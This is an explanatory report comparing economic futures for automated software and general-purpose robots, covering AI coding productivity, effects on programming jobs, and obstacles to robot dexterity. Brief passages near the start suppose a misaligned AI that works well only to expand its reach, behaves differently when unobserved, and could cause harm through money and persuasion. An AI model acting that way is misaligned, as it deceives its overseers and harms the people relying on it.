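# Automated software and general-purpose robots: three economic futures

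## The three futures and the two questions that separate them

Software automation is the use of AI to produce software, from writing code to specifying, testing and maintaining it. A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks in places not built for it, without new engineering for each task. AI already writes much of the world's new code, but general-purpose robots are still mostly a hope. The machines that automated manufacturing usually stand in one spot and repeat one task, as The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* notes, and robots meant for more varied work still struggle to fold a bedsheet. How people earn a living in the coming decades depends a good deal on whether AI succeeds with robots as it has with software. It also depends on whether the AI controlling those robots does what people want.

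To fix a leaking pipe under the sink in an old kitchen, someone has to find the leak (often not where the water is), reach past the waste trap, judge how much force a corroded nut will take, fit a new part and check the joint.

In the *hard-robotics future*, AI automates software, but general-purpose robots stay unreliable or costly for a decade or more. If a kitchen sink leaks, for example, AI may guess the fault from the customer's photograph, order the part and draft the invoice, and whoever sells that service takes a cut. A human plumber still does the repair and is paid for that work.

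In the *easy-robotics future*, AI that automates software also makes general-purpose robots cheap and reliable within a few years, and the robots do what their owners intend. When a robot mends a pipe, the customer pays the company that owns the robot, or pays nobody if the household has its own. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), the Spanish text of the same Economist editorial, leaves open the possibility that people will still earn something by supervising and maintaining the machines. The editorial offers less hope for office workers who plan to retrain as electricians or plumbers.

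In the *misaligned future*, robots become as capable as in the easy-robotics future, but the AI that runs them pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The robot may mend the pipe just as well, and for a while the same owner collects the fee. But if the AI does good work only because that gets it into more kitchens, it has no reason to continue once something else serves its goals better, and what it does then matters far more than who collects the fee.

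### Two questions, four combinations

Two yes-or-no questions separate the three futures. The first is whether AI that automates software also makes general-purpose robots easy to build, and the second is whether the AI does what people intend. This division is an analytical tool, not a forecast. The questions allow four combinations of answers, but the futures cover only three.

| | The AI does what people intend | The AI pursues other goals |
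|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose robots become easy** | Easy-robotics future | Misaligned future |
| **General-purpose robots stay hard** | Hard-robotics future | The omitted combination |

The omitted combination is a misaligned AI in a world without capable robots. It matters because an AI can be misaligned even if robots are clumsy. Such an AI could still do harm through computers, money and persuasion, though it would need people to keep the power stations running and to replace its chips. How long it would need them depends on progress in robotics. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy Lee ask whether today's robots perform badly because of their bodies or their brains. If brains are the obstacle, better AI could put existing bodies to use, and the remaining limit would be the number of robots built. If robot hands lack the necessary dexterity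 or sense of touch, the AI would depend on people for longer.

Misalignment here means a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its developers and users meant it to have. A robot that strips the thread on a nut because it misjudged the force is incompetent rather than misaligned. A robot that breaks into a house on its owner's orders isn't misaligned either, because it is doing what its owner intends. It therefore belongs to the easy-robotics future, in which owners may have bad intentions and may not share the proceeds.

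The question about robots is also imprecise. "Within a few years" and "a decade or more" don't cover robots that arrive in year seven. Robots could also become easy to build for reasons that have little to do with AI-written software. Consumer drones created a market for small, strong electric motors and electric cars brought better batteries, and both have helped to make humanoids cheaper, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. The reason robots become cheap makes little difference to the plumber, but it affects when they become cheap, because AI can speed up writing software far more easily than manufacturing motors.

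### What runs a robot

Writing software and controlling a robot's joints are rather different skills. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested general language models on a range of robot bodies, most of them simulated. The models could set motor forces directly, write a controller in code, train a policy (the program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into movements), or give high-level commands to an already trained policy. They mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete some navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a trained policy. On the humanoid, the hardest body in the study, no model ever got the robot to stand up from a collapsed position.

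A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Google introduced the term in July 2023 with its RT-2 model. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes the demonstration that made the idea catch on. Researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she had never appeared in the robot training data. The model had learned who she was from the internet and used that knowledge to direct the arm.

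Researchers disagree about whether robots will keep needing specialised policies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model released in September 2026, can specify gripper positions directly, but it pauses for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. In Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model may be able to handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thinks Astra is too slow and reacts too poorly to sudden changes to take over everything.

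Teleoperation means that a person controls a robot from a distance, either to do the work or to record training data. The Chinese company AgiBot records training data in a 3,000-square-metre building where people remotely control robots in settings such as a mock convenience store. Some delivery companies use teleoperation for the work itself, with people in low-wage countries overseeing small fleets of semi-autonomous vehicles. Teleoperation also makes videos of robots hard to judge, since a person in another room may be controlling the robot that waters a plant on camera.

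The simulation gap is the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator runs on a real robot. In a simulator, a robot can rehearse a movement thousands of times in seconds without breaking anything, but simulators are also wrong in ways nobody expects. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in a simulation that assumed workers would always walk to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and that small error had a large effect on performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports success rates of 89.4% on RLBench, a simulated manipulation benchmark, and 12% on real household tasks. Because the tasks differ, the difference between these figures doesn't measure the simulation gap, but it is a reason to be cautious about simulated scores.

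### "Hard" and "easy" on three scales

People who argue about whether robotics is hard often have different things in mind. Three scales help to separate them.

Breadth is the number of different tasks a robot can do in places and with objects that are new to it. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed without a person stepping in. The last scale is cost per hour of useful work, not the price of the robot. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) rates robots on similar measures, namely reliability, speed, cost and "transfer", the ability to cope with new objects and settings. This report includes speed in the cost scale, because a robot that takes four hours to do a one-hour job has done one hour of useful work.

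A rough formula shows how the parts of the cost fit together:

cost per useful hour = (P/H + m + s × w) / (v × r)

P is the robot's purchase price and H is the number of hours it works before it wears out. Upkeep and power cost m per hour. A remote operator paid w per hour attends for a share s of the time. The robot works at a fraction v of human speed and succeeds in a share r of its attempts. Suppose a robot costs $20,000, the price of 1X's Neo humanoid. The other numbers are guesses: 6,000 working hours, $1 an hour for upkeep and power, an operator paid $8 an hour for a quarter of the time, a quarter of human speed and 90% success. An hour of useful work then costs about $28. Halving the robot's price lowers that to about $21, and doubling its speed lowers it to about $14. The formula understates the cost of failures because it counts only the lost time, and a failed pipe repair can also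 ruin the floor.

A humanoid robot can be acrobatic and relatively cheap to buy, yet do little useful work. Humanoids made by Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, performed martial arts alongside people at the Spring Festival Gala in February 2026, a show that Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* calls stunning. The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (roughly $23,000). Yet entertainment, research and data collection accounted for over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026, according to Counterpoint, a research firm cited by Hindustan Times. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, describes a "blind gymnast" problem, in which a robot performs a routine it learned in simulation as though blindfolded, and falls when a kerb or a child gets in the way. A low purchase price helps little when it is spread over so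 few hours of useful work.

Amazon's Vulcan has roughly the opposite profile. It is a fixed arm that picks goods out of storage pods and stows them, from books to bags of sweets, at close to human speed, and it calls for a person in the rare cases it can't handle. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put the reliability of warehouse deployments like this one above 99%. That figure doesn't come from published logs, but continued commercial use makes it believable. However, Vulcan works in a zone without people and can barely move from its place, so it would be useless in a kitchen.

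How much reliability is enough depends on the job. Rivière and Denain think that a home robot that does laundry and cleaning with better than 90% reliability could open a large consumer market at around $20,000, but that warehouse picking requires 99%. Plumbing probably requires at least 99% too. The easy-robotics future requires machines that can handle most of the jobs in a trade in buildings they have never seen, fail so rarely that nobody needs to stand by, and cost less per hour of useful work than a human worker.

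### Moravec's paradox

Many roboticists expect those bars to stay high for a reason that goes back to Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that a computer could fairly easily match an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was hard, perhaps impossible, to give one "the skills of a one-year-old" in perceiving things and moving about. This became known as Moravec's paradox, the idea that what people find easy can be hard for machines, and the other way round. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives two examples. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which few people can do in their heads, but software took until the 2010s to match people at picking out the cats in a photograph, which anyone can do.

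Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so people do both without effort and don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult, but may not be especially complicated. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, gives a more mechanical explanation in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025). A robot skipping down a pavement touches only the ground, while someone climbing stairs or picking up a bottle uses vision to correct each movement while making it. Pathak sells robot software and has a stake in the outcome, but his explanation fits the blind gymnast well.

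The paradox is weaker than its fame suggests. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested it empirically. He thinks it reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on and can't predict what will be hard for AI next. He has a point, because many tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, and the paradox leaves them out. Erdil is more careful than the popular version and claims only that difficulty for people is at best a weak guide to difficulty for AI. In his example, the software did eventually catch up. The paradox is a decent description of how AI has developed so far, but it can't settle whether robotics will stay hard for another decade.

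### One after another, or side by side

The world could move from one future to another. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) treats hard and easy robotics as successive stages. In its model, machines can take over a kind of work once available computing power passes a threshold, which is far higher for physical work (work that needs a body on the spot) than for cognitive work (work that could be done through a computer from anywhere). In one worked example, computers take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The hard-robotics future lasts for the roughly 80 years in between. That length depends on the thresholds the model assumes, so the example illustrates the sequence but is not evidence of how long the hard-robotics stage would last.

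The change need not be sudden either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the dexterity of current general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, but says they are improving rapidly. It also says people would have to help build the first sophisticated robots, so industrial growth would start fairly gradually and then accelerate. A misaligned future could begin as an easy-robotics one and look the same for years, because how robots behave while people are checking on them reveals little about how they would behave otherwise.

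Different sectors can also be in different futures in the same year. Robots already deliver food in several cities and inspect underwater pipes, but they still do most tasks that involve handling objects only in the laboratory. Rivière and Denain attribute the split to how much error a task allows. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. A simulated humanoid test that the firm Artificial Analysis published in November 2026 showed a similar split. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine AI models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they racked five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials.

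It is less clear which sector comes next. Infobae reports an expert estimate that the first million humanoids could reach American kitchens and laundry rooms in 5 to 15 years, because the chores are simple and the robots need not be strong enough to be dangerous. Rivière and Denain see warehouses and logistics as the clearest near-term path, since a company can arrange a warehouse around its robots, while the layout of a home keeps changing. A home robot can be slow and clumsy but must handle many kinds of task, whereas a warehouse robot needs speed and precision at only a few. The easy-robotics future could therefore reach couriers while plumbers in the same area are still in the hard-robotics one.

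## How far AI has automated software, and what has happened to programmers' jobs

All three futures assume that AI automates software. From the weakest claim to the strongest, that can mean that AI writes most code, that it does most of software engineering, or that it can do nearly any job a person could do through a computer. AI writes most of the code at some companies, but there is little sign that it does most of the engineering, and it still fails far more often than it succeeds on a broad test of paid remote work.

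### Who writes the code

In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company accepted into its shared codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding tool Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and measured these shares itself.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar share at a mid-sized business software company that gave its developers unlimited use of commercial AI tools. By April 2026, about 90% of the company's pull requests (proposed changes to a program that other developers can inspect before they are merged) were labeled as AI-made. The researchers couldn't see how the company attached the label, so this figure is partly self-reported too.

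The visible share is much smaller in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined over 2,000 open-source repositories (project folders) belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests contained traceable signs of AI. This figure is best treated as a minimum, because a developer who copies code from a chat window may leave no trace.

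Even an accurate figure for the share of code AI writes would be a poor guide to the share of the work it does, because AI can produce lines with very little effort. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that the company concedes this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it released in September, describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Although AI writes four-fifths of Anthropic's code, the company's internal measures didn't show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

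### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code turns into software that people can use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's internal records to see when each developer started using an AI tool. They then matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with apparent non-adopters in the same week would have been less reliable, because by then many of the apparent non-adopters were using AI privately.

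AI coding tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of related changes) by about 40%. The total increase reached 140% with the second generation and 180% with the third. The effect was smaller on measures further removed from typing code.

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three generations (before = 1) |
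|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A release is a packaged version of a program that users can install. Before a release, people must review the pull requests, make the changes work together and decide that the result is ready. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to these human steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another in production. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at high values either can replace the other.

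A small calculation shows how restrictive 0.25 is. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it, with both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and more code adds nothing further unless people also put in more effort. The example assumes equal weights, which the study did not estimate. The elasticity could also change, since it reflects what the tools could do between 2022 and 2026. The 26% limit will change if AI learns to review and release software as well as write it.

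At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer told the engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a rise of 1.46 times. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted the tools and kept rising with use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't adopted yet, give average gains of roughly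 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. This is reasonable, but the company didn't hand out the tools at random, so the true effect could be well below 1.46 times.

The additional pull requests look like real work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas developers trying to game the target would have split their changes into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than the total. But the gain was about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, which is discouraging for a bank that runs on decades-old code. The researchers regard this company's results as an upper bound because its management was enthusiastic and it set no limits on AI spending.

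Most of the burden fell on code review. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but that measure wouldn't capture a security flaw that nobody notices for two years.

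Evidence from other projects is mixed on how much people review AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. In the open-source repositories, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI. But the difference disappears when *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* weights the data by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it.

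Finished software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and saw more new apps from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also don't cover software that companies write for their own use, which may already have users waiting for it.

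Better models might take over more of the engineering, and there are signs of progress. In a system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI both set that threshold and judged that the model meets it. On Senior SWE-bench, a test of senior-level programming tasks hosted by the data company Snorkel AI, the best listed models solve 34.7% of tasks with the required correctness and taste. That is too unreliable to replace a senior engineer, but the models might still be very useful to an engineer who can fix their failures.

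### Work done through a computer

Programming suits AI unusually well because a computer can run the code and report many of the errors, a check that most office work lacks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a test built from freelance projects that people had already been paid to do. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI developed the test.

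Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* contains 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, including architectural plans, product models, animations, audio editing, data analysis and web apps. The median project took 11.5 hours of human work, and the median price was $200. The AI receives the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

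When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026 the highest rate was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Fable 5, followed by 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators had judged the rest, according to The Decoder. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%.

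Better models don't account for all of this sixfold rise in under a year. The first tests allowed each agent to spend up to $30 per project. The later ones allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second AI that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. These changes may not matter much to an employer, since $150 is less than the median freelancer charged.

One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was misshapen and had no surface textures. A human evaluator who opens the model sees these flaws immediately. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators. An office that uses AI both to do the work and to check it could miss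 flaws like these for a long time.

The index can understate or overstate what AI can do. A floor plan that is nine-tenths right scores zero, even if it would save an architect a day. The projects also leave out much of what makes remote jobs hard. They come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and exclude work that involves talking to clients or waiting months to see whether something succeeded, so a 100% score would not mean that AI could replace a tutor or an account manager.

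Tests of newer models don't suggest that AI can do most remote work unaided. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The top model passes 45.9% of the 122 professional computer tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, where outcomes are easier to verify. The tasks and pass marks differ too much to treat that figure as a rise from 15.8%.

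### What cheaper software does to jobs

If AI lets each programmer produce twice as much software, half as many programmers could produce the old amount. But buyers may want more software once the price drops. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly they respond. At e = 0.5, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by about 0.5%, and at e = 1.5, by about 1.5%.

The number of programming jobs equals the quantity of software divided by output per programmer. If productivity doubles and the price halves, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^e while each unit needs half as much labour, so

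jobs after ÷ jobs before = 2^e ÷ 2 = 2^(e−1)

If e = 0.5, the result is 0.71, so a firm with 100 programmers ends up with 71. If e = 1.5, the result is 1.41, and the firm ends up with 141. If e = 1, the number of programmers stays the same. The same invention can therefore reduce jobs in one market and add them in another.

Productivity here has to be measured in finished software, since that is what customers buy. If it rises by a factor of g and the price falls in proportion, the number of jobs is multiplied by g^(e−1), where e is the price elasticity of demand. For the same two elasticities, using the effect on commits (g = 2.8) gives a multiplier of 0.60 to 1.67, while using the effect on releases (g = 1.3) gives 0.88 to 1.14. Based on releases, which are closer to finished software, AI coding tools should so far have changed the number of programming jobs only modestly in either direction.

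The formula assumes that prices fall as fast as productivity rises. If productivity doubles but sellers cut prices by only a quarter and keep the rest of the savings as profit, jobs fall to 77% of their former number, even with e = 1.5. The formula also assumes that programmers still make the software. At the company He and colleagues studied, managers had the largest proportional gain in pull requests, about 86%, and many of them had previously shipped little code.

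AI's running costs can also make the simple formula overestimate jobs. Suppose a piece of software costs $100, all of it programmers' pay, and AI then makes programmers a hundred times as productive but adds $5 in computing costs. The price falls to $6, not $1. With e = 1.5, people buy 68 times as much software, but each unit needs a hundredth of the labour, so jobs fall to 0.68 of the original number. The simple formula would have given ten times the original number.

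If AI needs no programmers at all, demand for software could grow a thousandfold without creating any programming work. Cheaper computing created more programming jobs in the past, but people still had to write every new program, so that history is weak evidence about full automation.

The right value of e is uncertain and probably differs by market. Many apps were already free, so their price could hardly fall, and people's time may have been the limit on their use. The flat use of new apps may therefore be a poor guide to demand for other software. A company that has wanted a better stock-control system for ten years could respond quite differently to lower prices. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related freelance projects. This fits the idea that clients order more work when it gets cheaper, but it could equally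 mean that ambitious clients are more likely to ask for AI. Both companies have a commercial interest in the first explanation.

### Young workers and the argument about the cause

The most discussed employment data cover all occupations exposed to AI, including programming. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records of millions of workers from the American payroll company ADP, up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

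According to the economists' own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), employment of young people has fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has grown by about 10% in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, hence the gap of 19%. About half of the gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job. Firms mainly hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing people, and base pay has changed little so far.

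The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it is still widening. It is largest where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more as an aid. The economists also distinguish codified knowledge, which a textbook can teach, from tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. Young workers have lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers have gained in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Language models trained on text would plausibly produce that pattern.

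Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025, Fortune (2026) reports. One possible cause is higher interest rates, which made expansion more expensive for companies that had been hiring with borrowed money or investors' cash. Another is remote work. The jobs that a language model can help with and the jobs that people can do from home are both mostly done at a computer. If new graduates learn less when their colleagues are at home, employers have a reason to prefer experienced staff in these occupations, whether or not anybody uses AI.

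Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap remains after they control for exposure to interest rates and remote work, and that it kept widening well after interest rates had peaked. These are good replies, though the one about remote work is less decisive than it sounds. When nearly the same occupations are open to both remote work and AI, there are few cases a statistical control can use to separate their effects. The difference between automating and assisting uses of AI is stronger evidence, because remote work doesn't obviously explain it.

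The timing casts doubt on AI as the only cause. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and Britain, but SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, dates their start to 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap opened before most people used generative AI. The gap also shrinks when they account for education, and is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and say they can't yet establish how much AI contributed.

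The gap also persists when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in the technology industry is unlikely to explain all of it. For the same reason, the 19% is not a measure of lost programming jobs.

The review figures suggest one reason why hiring might fall first among young programmers. If AI supplies the first draft of most changes, a company may want more people who can find the mistakes in a draft and fewer who are still learning to write one. However, He and colleagues found no significant difference in AI's effect on output between ordinary, senior and staff engineers, so the less senior ones weren't visibly worse at using the tools. They may still be worse at checking the results, which a count of pull requests wouldn't measure.

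## What makes general-purpose robotics hard

A failed program can run again in seconds, but when a robot drops a glass, someone may have to sweep it up before the robot can try again. Recovering from physical failures takes time and money, which helps explain why AI has progressed so much faster with code than with robots. Some obstacles are in software, where AI could plausibly help soon. Others are in hardware, or in installing robots in places designed for people.

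### What robots could do in early 2026

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated robots on 14 tasks for Epoch AI. They chose economically important tasks that involve skills useful in other jobs and had enough demonstrations or deployments to judge. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots in use today because those follow a script or a remote operator. For each task, they gave the best available robot, whatever its shape, one of five ratings.

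| Rating | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items | | Underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | | | Delivering food; carrying a person through a building |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish | |
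| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | |

The table probably overstates what robots can do, because its ratings for different tasks come from different machines. A general-purpose robot would have to match most of those ratings with one body. Much of the evidence also comes from companies' own videos and success rates.

Most of the robots were three to ten times slower than a person, but speed matters less when a robot can work long hours or nobody is waiting for it to finish. A robot that works at a fifth of human speed for 20 hours a day does four hours' worth of human work, and a household may not care how long the towels take while everyone is out. Costs vary widely. A humanoid from the American company Figure costs $130,000. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics machine that unloads heavy boxes from containers, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. It appears to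 be faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot. The underwater vehicle Hydrus costs $45,000, compared with over $1 million for its competitors, and can film pipes in place of divers.

Rivière and Denain regard transfer to new objects and settings as the main bottleneck. The company Physical Intelligence has some of the best results, including a robot that can fold 50 unfamiliar items in a home it has never seen. Its key-turning demonstration is weaker evidence of transfer, because the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on that particular lock. At Berkeley, a robot that helps assemble a shelf handles only one type of plank, and a person drives all the screws.

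### Scarce training data

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Hardly anyone had a reason to record the forces and joint angles involved in folding a shirt, so robotics companies have to make much of their own data. Typically, a person teleoperates a robot through a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recorded demonstrations. Even thousands of demonstrations may not be enough. Google DeepMind's shoe-lacing robot succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, and 40% of the time on a messier version after 3,000.

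Robots can also practise by themselves. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2015 experiment in which a robot reached 80% accuracy after 700 hours of grasping attempts. A 2016 project with about 3,000 hours of data reached 94.6%, although on a somewhat different measure. Some companies then filled rooms with robot arms that did nothing but grasp objects for months.

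Pretraining has made it easier to teach robots new tasks. A robot foundation model first learns from a broad collection of data, such as images, text and recordings from many robots, and then from examples of a specific task. The Toyota Research Institute compared one such model with policies trained for single tasks, across 1,800 runs on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The pretrained model did at least as well on nearly every task. Physical Intelligence says it needed less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of the tasks in a demanding public challenge. These results suggest that the data shortage is partly a start-up problem, because a company that has a good general model needs less new data for each further task.

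Some skills will still be hard to record. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) describes a Harvard graduate student who has performed the same brain surgery on mice hundreds of times. When asked what makes a surgery good, she said it was "more of an art than a science". A robot would have to learn from her movements, and perhaps from what she feels, because she can't put the skill into words.

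Testing is slow for the same reason as data collection. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that someone has to reset the scene after a trial on a real robot, which a language test doesn't require. Data scarcity is mainly a software problem, since better learning methods and simulators would reduce the number of recordings a robot needs. But researchers still need real robots to find out whether the methods work.

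### Fast control under contact

A robot crossing a room has time to correct its course, but once it touches something, it may have only milliseconds to react. *In good hands* gives the examples of steadying a package that has started to slip and stopping a knife just before it cuts into the table.

A robot has little time to react when an object starts to slip from its grip. An object in free fall drops ½gt² in t seconds, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. It falls about a tenth of a millimetre in 5 milliseconds, about 2 millimetres in 20 milliseconds, and 1.2 metres in half a second, which is more than the height of a kitchen counter. Friction slows a slipping object, but a model that takes seconds to compute the robot's next movement would still be far too late.

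According to Communications of the ACM, a robot hand must process data from vision and touch in about 10 to 20 milliseconds and complete each control step in about 1 to 5 milliseconds. Large AI models are hard to run that fast on a computer small enough for a robot to carry. The human nervous system has the same difficulty and divides the work, with reflexes tightening a grip before the person has thought about it. *A hierarchical sensorimotor control framework for human-in-the-loop robotic hands* (Seminara, Dosen and colleagues, 2023) proposes organising the control of artificial hands in similar layers. A large model could then choose which object to pick up while a small, fast program maintains the grip.

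Layered control relies mostly on software and computer chips, but it can't fully compensate for a slow motor. Electric motors and their gearboxes take time to change speed, so a robot's finger can move too late even when a fast program sends it the right command.

### Touch and hands

The best-known case against today's humanoids comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that companies such as Figure and Tesla are collecting the wrong data. They film people doing chores and hope a neural network will learn dexterity from the videos.

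Brooks argues that in machine learning's successes with speech recognition, image labelling and language models, engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered, even though the systems seem to have learned everything from raw data. Speech systems, for example, commonly cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separate it into frequency bands. Much of that technique came from telephone engineers, who spent decades working out which parts of a voice a distant listener needs. There is no comparable tradition of recording, transmitting or replaying touch, and Brooks concludes that nobody yet knows what data to give a robot's neural network.

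He then argues that dexterity depends on these missing data. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 mechanoreceptors, nerve endings that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object beginning to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

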